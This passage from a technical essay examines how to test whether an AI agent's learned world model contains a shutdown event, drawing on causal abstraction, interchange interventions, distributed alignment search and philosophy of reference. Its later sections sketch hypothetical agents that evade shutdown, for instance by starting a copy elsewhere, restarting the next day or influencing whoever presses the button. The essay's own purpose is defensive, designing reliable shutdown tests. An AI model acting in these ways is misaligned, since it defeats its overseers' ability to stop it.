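and it keeps the agent active if $H_2$ is greater than 1/2. Its output is correct for all four inputs. The tester wants to know where, if anywhere, it holds the value of $S$. One experiment goes as follows:

1. Choose a base input, here button down and work available. The activations are (2, 0) and the agent is idle.
2. Choose a source input, here button up and no work. The activations are (0, 0).
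3. Ask what the role model predicts if $S$ takes its value from the source and everything else comes from the base. With $S=0$ and $W=1$, the agent is active.
4. Run the network on the source and record the candidate activations. Run it on the base, overwrite the candidate with the recorded values, and let the network compute its output.
5. Compare the output with the prediction.

If the candidate is $H_2$, the overwritten activations are (2, 0), the agent stays idle, and the comparison fails. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the two outputs agree. The four inputs give 16 ordered pairs, counting those that use the same input twice. For 12 of them, the role model predicts that swapping $S$ leaves the output unchanged. The table shows the agent's activity for the other four pairs, and its last row gives the accuracy over all 16.

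| Base $(B,W)$ | Source $(B,W)$ | Role model | Swap $H_1$ | Swap $H_2$ | Swap both | Swap $H_1-H_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy, 16 pairs | | | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

In the last column, the tester takes the difference $H_1-H_2$ from the source and keeps the sum $H_1+H_2$ from the base. The difference equals $2B$ and the sum equals $2W$, so this swap changes the network's record of shutdown but not its record of the work.

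$H_1$ reaches an accuracy of 75 per cent without having any effect on the output, so a tester needs to know what a useless candidate would score. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, separate out the "impactful" pairs, where the swap should change the output. Of the four impactful pairs here, $H_1$ gets none right, $H_2$ gets three and the difference gets all four.

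The test needs the variable for work. Under the original three-variable role model, the agent's activity depends only on $S$, so every swap should reproduce the source's output. Swapping a whole layer always does that, so every layer of every well-behaved controller would score 100 per cent. A second cause of shutdown is just as useful, because as long as $S=B$, the network's record of the button scores as well as a record of shutdown would. If a technician can also pull a plug, there are eight inputs and 64 pairs. In a controller that stores the press and the plug separately, swapping only the record of the press agrees with the role model in 56 of those pairs.

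In the general theory of Geiger and colleagues, the state map for an interchange analysis, which uses these swaps, gives a value only to activations that some input produces, a restriction the exact check did not have. The map labels those activations by running the role model on the same input. If two inputs produce the same activations but the role model assigns them different values of $S$, the match fails. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report the argument that this restriction ensures the network receives only values it would actually compute, unlike in experiments that add noise or insert constants.

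The restriction makes shutdown harder to test. Suppose a controller has one activation for each of the two parallel relays, and every input leaves both relays in the same position. Swapping both activations together cannot distinguish the AND map from the OR map, so the tester has to swap one alone. But swapping only part of a layer weakens the argument for the restriction, because values that each occur normally may not occur together. In the table's last pair, swapping $H_2$ gives (2, 1), which none of the four inputs produces.

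### Rotating before swapping

The example was easy because someone had written down the equations and could see that $H_1-H_2$ was the right quantity. In a trained network, a concept may lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looks for such directions. It rotates the layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates, and rotates the result back:

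$$h_{\text{new}}=R^{-1}\big((I-\Pi)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}+\Pi\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $R$ is the rotation, $I$ leaves a list unchanged, and $\Pi$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. In the two-activation controller, rotating the axes by 45 degrees and swapping one coordinate gives the perfect score in the table.

To find the rotation $R$, the tester feeds the network many base and source pairs and uses the role model to compute what each swap should do. A training algorithm then gradually adjusts $R$ to bring the network's outputs closer to those predictions, while the network and the role model stay fixed. Because $R$ is trained to match the role model's predictions, a fair score requires pairs that were not used in training.

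The tester still chooses the layer and the number $k$. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns a mask that gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, so the tester doesn't have to try different values of $k$. The coordinates outside the swapped part can carry other variables of the role model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also sets aside a subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour, the network's equivalent of the status lamp.

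### What experiments have found

The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues explains interchange interventions using a network that adds three numbers. If the network first adds the first two numbers, $x$ and $y$, some group of activations should hold their sum. Copying the values of that group from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should make the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

Geiger and colleagues tested two networks on a difficult set of sentence pairs. The task was to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A fine-tuned BERT, then a widely used language model, got 88.5 per cent right on unseen pairs, while a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, got 46.3 per cent. The high-level model was the logical procedure that had generated the labels, which works out the relation between corresponding phrases and combines these relations. The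 researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and performed all one million swaps at each candidate place. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap in either direction matched the high-level model. For almost every phrase, this set was much larger in BERT than in the BiLSTM.

They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a concept from activations. The probes could detect the relation between two noun phrases at almost every location tested, but swaps affected the output as predicted at only a few. A network can therefore carry information it never uses, which makes probes unreliable evidence for a shutdown rule on the mechanism reading. A probe might detect a record of the button press that doesn't influence whether the agent stops.

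The first experiment in the paper that introduced DAS used a small network and an equality task. Given four objects, the network had to output true if the first two matched and the last two matched, or if neither pair did. The proposed algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two answers. In the first layer, which had 16 activations, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 using eight rotated coordinates for each of the two comparisons. A brute-force search over groups of unrotated activations reached 0.60. By the third layer, the DAS score had fallen to 0.50, so that layer no longer held the two answers separately. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three attempts and were measured on the input pairs used for training.

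Another experiment used a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, and some contained a negation. DAS scored 1.00 for a causal model with two variables, one for the negation and one for the relation between the two differing words, such as "car" and "taxi". The brute-force scores printed for BERT can't serve as a baseline because they are identical to the nine printed for the small network, which looks like a copying error. The unrotated activations closest to the learned directions scored about 0.5.

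Geiger and colleagues then applied a second rotation inside the part that seemed to hold the relation between the words. This split it into separate records of the two words, with an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98, so the network had stored the words but had not yet computed their relation. In the equality network, the same procedure failed to split the record of a match into records of the objects. A shutdown candidate may also consist of separate records, for example one of the press and another of the pulled plug. Swapping both records together would have the effects expected of a shutdown event, but a rule that reads only one of them will miss some shutdowns.

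As a check, they ran DAS on networks with random weights that performed the equality task at chance. DAS could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take the experiment as evidence that DAS does not construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but it also shows that DAS can score above chance by searching a large hidden layer, even in a network that never learned the task.

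The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues is the most systematic comparison so far. Its causal-variable track sets fixed tasks for finding a named variable in a language model. One task is multiple choice, where the variables are the position of the right answer and the letter the model gives. Another is two-digit addition, where the variable is whether a one is carried to the tens column. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. A third task asks for facts about cities, and the aim is to change one attribute, such as the continent, without changing the country or the language.

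*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries on the same track. One team submitted two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions to the training. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps in the best layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The third column is for a method that learns which unrotated activations to swap, and the last is for the better of the two extensions.

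| Variable | Whole layer at one position | Selected activations | DAS | Extension of DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Position of the answer | 68 | 73 | 91 | 94 |
| Carried one | 45 | 58 | 65 | 65 |
| Continent of a city | 62 | 80 | 83 | 89 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 59 | 64 | 79 |
| Language of a city | 57 | 64 | 70 | 79 |

The letter is close to the output, so swapping everything works, as it would for a record that the agent is about to stop. The answer's position lies deeper, and separating it from the letter requires a rotation. Only half the city swaps should change the answer, so a candidate with no effect would score about 50. Swapping the whole layer scores little better because it transfers all three attributes at once.

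No method found the variable for the carried one. In Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, Mueller and colleagues judge the results to be no better than chance. They suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. Non-linear methods might find it if it is stored that way, but Arad and colleagues warn that such methods are expressive enough to find variables that the network does not contain. This is provably possible when the map is unrestricted. The simpler extension did about as well as the more flexible one, so at least these gains did not require the extra flexibility.

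The benchmark also tested sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features from a network's activations without being told what to look for. Their features were no better than the plain activations, which makes searching such a dictionary a less promising way to find shutdown. DAS has the advantage of being supervised by the high-level model, which a designer with a role model can supply.

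Unlike the benchmark, a shutdown test should keep the examples that the model gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues discard every example on which the model answers the base or the source incorrectly, since they want to explain how it succeeds. An agent that sometimes ignores a valid shutdown request gives wrong answers in the cases that matter most, and this filter would remove them. The benchmark's scores are also averages, so even the 94 per cent for the position of the answer does not limit how often the worst allowed intervention fails.

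### World models, simulated agents and shutdown

The board game Othello offers a cleaner case of a network that represents a world. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. Probes could still recover the state of each square from the network's activations. When the researchers altered the activations to change the represented colour of a piece, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. They intervened on the network's mechanism, but this identified activations that represent part of the predicted world. A shutdown rule would need the same kind of link between an activation and the predicted value of $S$.

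Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found activations that represented where the agent would later move and where it would push boxes, and altering these activations changed its behaviour. Plans are more like shutdown than pieces on a board are, because they concern the agent's own future activity. But neither project tested a causal model in which one unknown event has an upstream cause and a downstream effect.

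No published study appears to have run the test on a shutdown variable. None of the benchmark's tasks involves shutdown. Experiments that give language-model agents shutdown requests, such as those with signed and unsigned requests, measure whether the agent stops, not whether an internal variable plays the shutdown role. Saulus and colleagues describe most current applications of causal abstraction as tests of a model that an expert proposes, so the method already has the form this test needs.

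A first experiment could use recorded sessions that independently vary whether a valid shutdown request has arrived, whether an operator has issued a separate halt command, and whether any work remains. The most useful source would be a session in which the work is finished and nobody has asked the agent to stop. Swapping the record from that session into one with unfinished work should leave the agent working if the record truly represents shutdown, but would halt the agent if the record only means "about to stop".

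### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

On the prediction reading, the tester needs the causal model that the agent's predictions imply. If the network takes a description of an intervention as input and outputs a forecast, the tester can run every query from the exact check on the network directly. Many agents only choose actions, but two theorems establish when those choices are enough to reconstruct a model of the environment.

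Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes one decision after learning how the environment has changed. The changes include setting a variable to a value, altering its value according to a fixed function, and random mixtures of such interventions. If the agent decides optimally after all of them, its decisions are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects its utility. The result holds for almost all settings of the probabilities.

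A small bet shows how this works. The agent can load a truck, which pays 1 if the supply stays on and 0 if it is cut, or wait, which always pays 0.5. A tester wants to know $p$, the probability that pressing the button cuts the supply. The tester announces that someone will press the button, but that with probability $q$ an engineer will also hold the supply on. Loading then pays $1-(1-q)p$ on average. The tester raises $q$ until the agent switches from waiting to loading. If it switches at $q=0.375$, then

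$$1-0.625\,p=0.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=0.8.$$

The tester then repeats the procedure with the button held up to get the corresponding probability without a press. If the two probabilities differ, the tester can conclude, without looking inside the agent, that the button affects the supply.

An imperfect agent's choices give only an approximate value of $p$. If the agent may lose up to 0.02 by choosing wrongly, the value of loading at the switch lies between 0.48 and 0.52, so $p$ lies between about 0.77 and 0.83. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the agent's loss when that loss is small. A weak causal influence can go undetected because of this error.

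The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects its utility, as loading the truck does not affect the supply. This excludes the shutdown problem, where the agent may influence the person at the button and decides whether to obey. The theorem also requires an agent whose best decision changes with the environment. Before the observation, an agent with utility indifference acts as though nobody will press the button. Its choices at that stage would be the same for any probability of a press, so no tester could recover that probability from them.

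A 2025 theorem by Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt allows actions that change the environment and covers agents that pursue goals with many successive parts. The environment must have a finite number of fully observed states and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The theorem can be used to recover the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

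The tester offers the agent a choice between two goals for $n$ attempts at the action. One goal is for the transition to happen at most $k$ times, and the other is for it to happen more than $k$ times. If pulling a lever opens a relay 98 times in 100, a competent agent offered 200 attempts will change its preference near $k=196$. The tester estimates $P$ by dividing the value of $k$ at which the agent switches by $n$.

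The error depends on how competent the agent is. Suppose its chance of achieving any goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. One of the two goals always has a chance of at least 1/2, so the agent never picks a goal with a chance below $(1-\delta)/2$. The number of successes has variance $nP(1-P)$, and Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, then limits how far from $nP$ the switch can occur. The theorem's bound is

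$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimate and $n$ is the number of parts in the longest goals. For the lever, with $n=201$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.015. Rare failures take much longer goals. To measure a failure rate of one in a thousand to within one in a thousand, the agent must be equally competent at goals with more than 2,200 parts. For agents that care only about the immediate next step, the authors prove that no such recovery is possible.

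A permanent shutdown violates the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, because no action by the agent leads out of it. It also prevents the tester from asking for repeated attempts. The theorem can apply to a shutdown after which staff restart the agent, if the environment's fixed probabilities include the restart. It can also apply to parts of the mechanism that an active agent can operate repeatedly, such as a relay on a test bench.

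Both results concern information that a tester can extract from behaviour. They do not locate that information in the network, so designers get a model they can search but no activation that a rule could read. Richens and Everitt also assume that the tester already has the list of variables and knows the utility function, and the 2025 theorem assumes that the list of states is given. If a tester lists "main supply cut" among the variables, the method returns probabilities for the main supply, whether or not the agent's own model treats it as a separate variable.

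With forty voltages in place of the main supply, the method returns a very large table of transitions, and the tester still has to find the combination of voltages that means shutdown. The tester can use the table to work out the effects of interventions if the state contains everything that influences the next step, because a state then has the same future whether someone set a relay by hand or the relay moved by itself. The exact check can then run on the table one step at a time. But with forty lines, each action in each of the $2^{40}$ states would need its own series of questions.

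## False matches and how to detect them

A candidate can pass every comparison in the test without being a shutdown event. The state map may be so flexible that it would match anything, the role model may leave out something people care about, or several parts of the world model may fit the role.

### A map that fits any network

Allowing testers to redescribe a network's activations before they look for shutdown helps them find records that are spread over many activations. Without a limit on the redescription, however, they can find anything. Denis Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network. They allow every lossless change of variables within a layer, and they restrict interventions to swaps. The assumptions are:

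1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it without a tie.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own activation, in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
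5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers, the networks behind most language models, when their weights are random and their activations are exact real numbers. The third assumption can fail because some language models may be unable to produce certain words whatever their activations are, but this seems to be rare in practice.

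The controller with two activations, whose role model is $S=B$ and $A=W(1-S)$, shows how the proof works. We number its four inputs from 1 to 4, where input 1 is "no press, no work" and input 4 is "press, work". We then describe the activations by two new coordinates, both equal to the input's number, so input 1 gives (1, 1) and input 4 gives (4, 4). The first coordinate is the candidate for $S$.

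If a tester copies the first coordinate from input 1 into a run on input 4, the result is (1, 4). No input produces this combination, so the tester can choose which activations it stands for. The role model predicts an active agent because $S=0$ and $W=1$. The tester therefore picks any unused activations that make the network output "active". Of the twelve mismatched combinations, three need activations that keep the agent active and nine need activations that stop it. The controller has infinitely many activations of each kind, so the map can agree with the role model on all 16 pairs of inputs.

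This match is not evidence of how the controller handles shutdown, because the tester wrote the right answers into the map. A meaningless variable can match just as well. Let $Q$ be 1 when exactly one of $B$ and $W$ is 1, and let $A=WQ$. This role model gives the same activity as the original for every input, and the tester can build a perfect map for $Q$ in the same way, although nobody would call $Q$ a shutdown.

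A shutdown rule that used such a map would also be useless. To find $S$, its software would take the input's number from the first coordinate, look up whether that input includes a press, and compute $S=B$. It would report a shutdown after every press, whether or not the machines had stopped.

The theorem does not undermine the exact check on the two parallel relays. The tester kept the world model's own variables in that check, and only one of the 16 ways of reading $S$ passed.

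### Perfect scores on random networks

A perfect map may exist even if no training method can find it. To see how much the theorem matters in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: one that keeps the original activations, a linear one like the rotations in DAS, and a non-linear one built from a small reversible neural network. They scored each by interchange intervention accuracy on held-out inputs.

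One experiment repeated the equality task from the original work on DAS. Accuracy again fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, but stayed nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The most flexible map still scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights, which had never learned the task.

Training did not always find a map. When the algorithm's middle variable held a copy of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. Further tests suggested that the network contained the information but that the non-linear map was too small to use it.

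The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. A typical text introduces Juana and Kristi, then stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one middle variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Of the four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100 per cent on randomly initialized models of every size.

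These random models do not solve the task, so they violate the fifth assumption. The map can probably compensate because it determines the activations after each swap, and so can supply answers that the model lacks.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through its training. The model began to master the task at about step 3,000. The most complex map, with eight layers, was nearly perfect before and throughout training. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

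### Newman's objection

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of running a program make the notion trivial. Newman's objection seems a closer parallel for the shutdown test, because it also applies to Ramsey sentences.

Newman was criticizing Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern in which some relation connects its parts, but not what the relation is. He replied that any collection with the right number of members can be arranged in any pattern if any relation may count. The two-clause theory of shutdown has this problem if we replace "causes" as well as "shutdown" with a variable:

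$$\exists R\,\exists x\,\big(\text{pressing the button } R\ x\ \wedge\ x\ R\ \text{the agent's activity stopping}\big).$$

Let $x$ be the colour of the canteen door, and let $R$ hold only between the press and that colour, and between that colour and the stop. The sentence is then true, as it would be in any warehouse that contained a press, a stop and some third thing.

Lewis avoided trivial matches by treating "causes" as an old term with a fixed meaning. The equations of a structural causal model (SCM) serve the same purpose as long as the variables stay fixed. They no longer do so if the variables can be redefined without restriction, because what counts as setting a variable depends on how the variables are defined. A network then needs little more than enough room for the algorithm, different activations for different inputs, and the right outputs to match the algorithm perfectly.

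The parallel with Newman's argument fails in one respect, because nothing in that argument corresponds to the third assumption, which requires the layer to have control over the output. Repainting the canteen door does not stop the agent, but swapping the first coordinate in the controller can, because the map turns each swap into a definite change of activations. A status lamp with no effect on the agent does not meet the assumption, however many states the lamp has and however a tester relabels them. Even an unrestricted match therefore shows that the candidate's layer can stop the agent, but it does not show that the candidate is a record of shutdown.

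### The reply from defenders of causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. Anyone who carries out the swaps gets exactly the control that the algorithm describes, and can change one variable without changing the others. They conclude that the network implements the algorithm, even if the map is highly artificial. But they hold that a claim of this kind can be true without being a good explanation of what the network does.

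They illustrate the difference with two circuits for the equality task. The first compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two answers. The second compares only the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The first comparison and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so a lossless change of variables turns the second circuit into the first. But the interventions become awkward. To set the first comparison to "same" in the second circuit, a tester must also rewrite the rule for the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair.

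Many people would say that the second circuit does not really use the first circuit's algorithm. Geiger and colleagues attribute this intuition to people wanting explanations to help them predict behaviour on new inputs, after further learning, and on tasks that nobody has fully specified. If a child solves the task for shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we expect the child to solve it for arrows too. That expectation is reasonable only if the algorithm runs on "vehicles native to how the system works".

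This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't make an unrestricted match safe to use. A shutdown rule has to work on untested inputs and after the agent has learned more, and Geiger and colleagues themselves ask for more than implementation in these cases.

### Limiting the map

Testers usually allow only linear maps. In the two-activation controller, a tester who rotates the activations and swaps one coordinate can choose only the angle. That angle determines the result of every swap, so the tester can't choose the answers one by one. The best angle gets 16 of 16 outputs correct for $S$, but only 13 of 16 for the meaningless variable $Q$. The unrestricted map gets all 16 correct for both.

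Before trusting a score for $S$, the tester can run the same search for a control, which is a role model with the same overall behaviour but a meaningless middle variable like $Q$. If the search does equally well, the score for $S$ is no evidence of a shutdown event. A network with random weights can also serve as a control. In the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map failed this comparison because it scored as well before training as after, whereas the linear map passed.

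Linear maps don't fully protect against false matches. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may also learn part of the task. Rotations of large layers have many adjustable angles, more than 8 million for a layer of 4,096 activations. This may be why DAS scored above chance on random networks with very large hidden layers.

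A linear map can even find a false match in a tiny network. Suppose a controller has four activations. $W$ is 1 when there is work, $H$ and $L$ are both 1 after a press, and $K$ is 0 for every input. The agent is active if

$$W-H-2K>\tfrac12.$$

In normal operation, $H$ stops the agent, $L$ has no effect, and $K$ could affect the agent but never changes. Suppose an intervention rotates the $L$ and $K$ axes by 45 degrees, replaces the base's $L+K$ with the source's, and keeps the base's $L-K$. If the base has no press and the source has one, $L$ and $K$ both become $1/2$, and $K$ stops the agent. If the base has a press and the source has none, $K$ becomes $-1/2$ and cancels the effect of $H$, so the agent works if there is work to do. The swap gives the right output for all 16 pairs, even though the network doesn't normally use $L+K$ to stop the agent.

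Makelov and colleagues described such cases as interpretability illusions, in which an intervention acts through a pathway that is normally dormant. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* recounts Wu and colleagues' reply that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network. That is not enough for a rule that has to read the variable, because if a fault sets $L$ to 1, the rule will register a shutdown while the agent carries on working. The tester can detect this false match by checking whether swaps produce unusual values. Here the swaps set $K$ to 1/2 or $-1/2$, which no input does, while swapping $H$ uses only its ordinary values.

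A test limited to linear maps can also reject a real shutdown event. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern of activations and its position in the pattern's size. No linear map can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. But if the world model with two slots and a pointer kept its records of shutdown and activity in the slots, a linear map would have trouble isolating the event, because looking up the right slot is not a linear operation.

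Nobody has a principled rule for how complex the map should be allowed to be, and researchers never settled the same question for probes. It is probably best to report the score at several levels of complexity, alongside the controls, and to distrust any match that appears only when the map is complex enough to match the controls too.

### Testing on new kinds of cases

A map that only memorizes answers should fail on swaps left out of its training, but holding out a random sample is not enough to detect it. Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on random Pythia models even with held-out texts. When they also kept every name in the test texts out of training, the learned map's accuracy was low.

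For shutdown, the held-out cases should therefore differ in kind from the training cases. A tester could learn the map from button presses alone and then check it on sessions where a technician pulls the plug, or learn it from packing jobs and check it on deliveries. If part of the model does represent shutdown, it should take the right value in the new cases without any change to the map.

Testers can only hold out the kinds of cases they think of. A failure on held-out cases is also hard to interpret, since a network may have a real shutdown mechanism that responds to buttons but not to plugs. The failure does not prove that the original match was an artefact, but it still matters because the rule would miss shutdowns caused by pulling the plug.

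### A shutdown that starts a copy

Limits on the map are no help if the role model leaves out something important. Suppose that pressing the button suspends the agent in the warehouse and starts a copy elsewhere:

$$P=U,\qquad C=P,\qquad A=1-C,\qquad E=C.$$

Here $P$ is the button, $C$ is the command that suspends the agent and starts the copy, $A$ is the agent's activity in the warehouse, and $E$ is the copy's activity. The tester reads $B$ from $P$, $S$ from $C$, and the role model's activity from $A$. If the tester may intervene on all four variables, all 162 comparisons agree with the three-variable role model.

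The map is so simple that no restriction on maps would exclude $C$. Disturbing the leftover variables doesn't expose it either, because $E$ has no effect on the other three variables. The theorem that permits removing a status lamp from a model also permits removing the copy.

The designers can exclude $C$ by defining the activity anchor as $A\vee E$, which is 1 if the agent or its copy is running. When somebody presses the button and nobody intervenes, $A=0$ and $E=1$, so there is still activity, but the role model requires that there be none. This conflict is between two anchors, the button and the activity, so no way of reading $S$ can remove it. A single such run is enough to show that nothing in this world model plays the shutdown role.

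"Anywhere" is harder to anchor than "in the warehouse". In a new world model, the copy might appear only as a higher load on rented computers, and the designers would have to recognize that load as the agent's activity. If the world model does not represent the copy at all, no anchor will reveal it. An agent that stops completely and restarts itself the next day would also pass, unless the role model specifies how long the agent must stay inactive.

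No finite role model can exclude every false match of this type. If a world model matches exactly, it still matches exactly after we add a variable that copies the value of $S$ and affects nothing else, whatever that variable represents. The variable could represent a copy of the agent, a contract that hires someone to continue its work, or a message that disables the button on another machine. Designers can add a clause to exclude each of these, but each new clause may contain a false belief.

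An easier precaution is to list everything else the candidate affects. The tester sets $C$ to 0 and then to 1 in every context and records which variables change. In this model they are $A$ and $E$. Since $E$ is not in the role model, someone has to find out what it represents. The list would be long for a real warehouse, where a shutdown also affects the lighting, the temperature and the backlog of orders. Reviewers could begin with variables that serve the agent's ordinary goal. If orders keep leaving the building after $C\leftarrow 1$, something is still doing the agent's work, although it may only be a human crew.

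### When several candidates pass

More than one candidate can have a sensible map and a complete role. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* measured how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The networks were trained on logical functions such as exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

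The researchers tested two algorithms for XOR on one network with two hidden layers of three activations each. They found 159 maps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, even after excluding maps that another map extended. They also searched first for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone, then interpreted the activations in those parts as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

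As the hidden layers widened from two to five activations, the median number of perfect maps rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000, among networks that had any. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect map. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four functions. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 parts of its last few layers that each reproduced the behaviour of those layers.

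These counts overstate the difficulty for a shutdown test in one way, because the designers have fixed the role model and don't have to choose between rival algorithms. They still have to choose which part of the network represents shutdown. Simplicity may not narrow the candidates to one, since it did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

Some of these multiple matches arise because the candidates are successive steps in one causal chain. In a chain of twelve relays, a press opens the first, each relay opens the next, and the last stops the agent. As with the two relays in series, every relay fits the role as long as nobody sets the others. A network that passes a record of shutdown from layer to layer is a similar chain. The candidates agree until something interferes between them, and then a rule that uses the wrong one can fail.

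By the standard in Lewis's 1970 paper, "shutdown" would name none of the twelve relays. This is a sensible default for a safety rule because it makes the designers say more about what they mean, and adding anchors is a good way to do that. Suppose that pulling the technician's plug opens relay 7 directly, and that relay 9 controls a lamp in the control room. The designers add two clauses to the role model: pulling the plug causes shutdown, and shutdown lights the lamp. Relays 1 to 6 no longer fit, because they stay closed when someone pulls the plug. Nor do relays 10 to 12, because opening one of them by hand does not light the lamp. Only relays 7, 8 and 9 remain. But if the designers confuse this lamp with another one, the lamp clause may exclude the right relays.

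Lewis's later work suggests a way to choose among the remaining candidates. In the 1980s he argued that a few properties are natural because they mark real similarities between things, while most are arbitrary collections. He held that people's words refer to the more natural candidates when several interpretations fit what they say. A program would need a measure of naturalness, such as how short a candidate's definition is in terms of the world model's variables. By that measure, "relay 7 is open" is more natural than "relay 7 is open before Tuesday, or relay 9 is open from Tuesday on".

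This measure depends on the choice of variables, because an unrestricted change of variables can turn the second condition into a single variable with a short name. Lewis's view that naturalness is a feature of the world, not of a vocabulary, doesn't give a program anything to compute. Geiger and colleagues point out that an appeal to naturalness would have to rest on something beyond manipulation and control.

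Designers who give naturalness too much weight could also mistake the command that suspends the agent and starts a copy for shutdown. That command is a single variable, whereas the absence of activity anywhere may be a complicated condition on thousands of machines. Designers should use naturalness only to choose between candidates that have already passed testing with activity anywhere as the anchor.

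## What to conclude from a match, a near match or no match

After the search, the designers have to decide what has happened to the shutdown event and what to do with the rule that refers to it. There are four possible results.

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it | What to do with the shutdown rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact realizer | A reductive shift: the new model still contains the event, in other terms | A missing clause, too few interventions or contexts, or a map flexible enough to fit anything | Rewrite the rule to use the map, once the candidate has passed the checks for false matches |
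| Several exact realizers | A reductive shift, with a role too weak to single out one event | Successive steps in one mechanism, or a map that is too flexible | Add clauses or anchors until one candidate is left; until then, count the agent as shut down only if all candidates agree |
| One realizer within tolerance | A reductive shift in which the old theory of shutdown was slightly wrong | Learning errors in the world model, or a candidate that fails only under an intervention the agent could choose | Examine the failures; accept the candidate if the fixed clauses hold and no rival is about as close |
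| None | Little, unless someone has proved that no map exists | An incomplete search, a false clause, a misplaced anchor, or a world model too coarse to represent the event | Keep the agent on its old model or switch it off by hand, and find out which explanation is right |

The advice on several realizers departs from *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, in which a name with two realizers refers to nothing. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis came to think it might be better to call such a name ambiguous, as the philosopher Hartry Field had done. Field's example was Newton's word "mass", which could stand for either of two quantities in relativity theory. He counted a sentence with such a word as true only if it was true on both readings. In the chain of twelve relays, "the agent has shut down" would then be true only when all twelve are open. This cautious reading is useful because any disagreement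 among the relays is a sign that something has interfered with the mechanism.

### How near is near enough

Lewis held that a name can refer to something that fits its theoretical role imperfectly but nearly enough, though he thought "nearly enough" was vague. Joseph Priestley called the gas he discovered in 1774 "dephlogisticated air", and Lewis supposed it was indeterminate whether this name refers to oxygen or to nothing. Software has to treat the shutdown event as either present or absent, so its designers must choose a cutoff that the meaning of "shutdown" does not determine.

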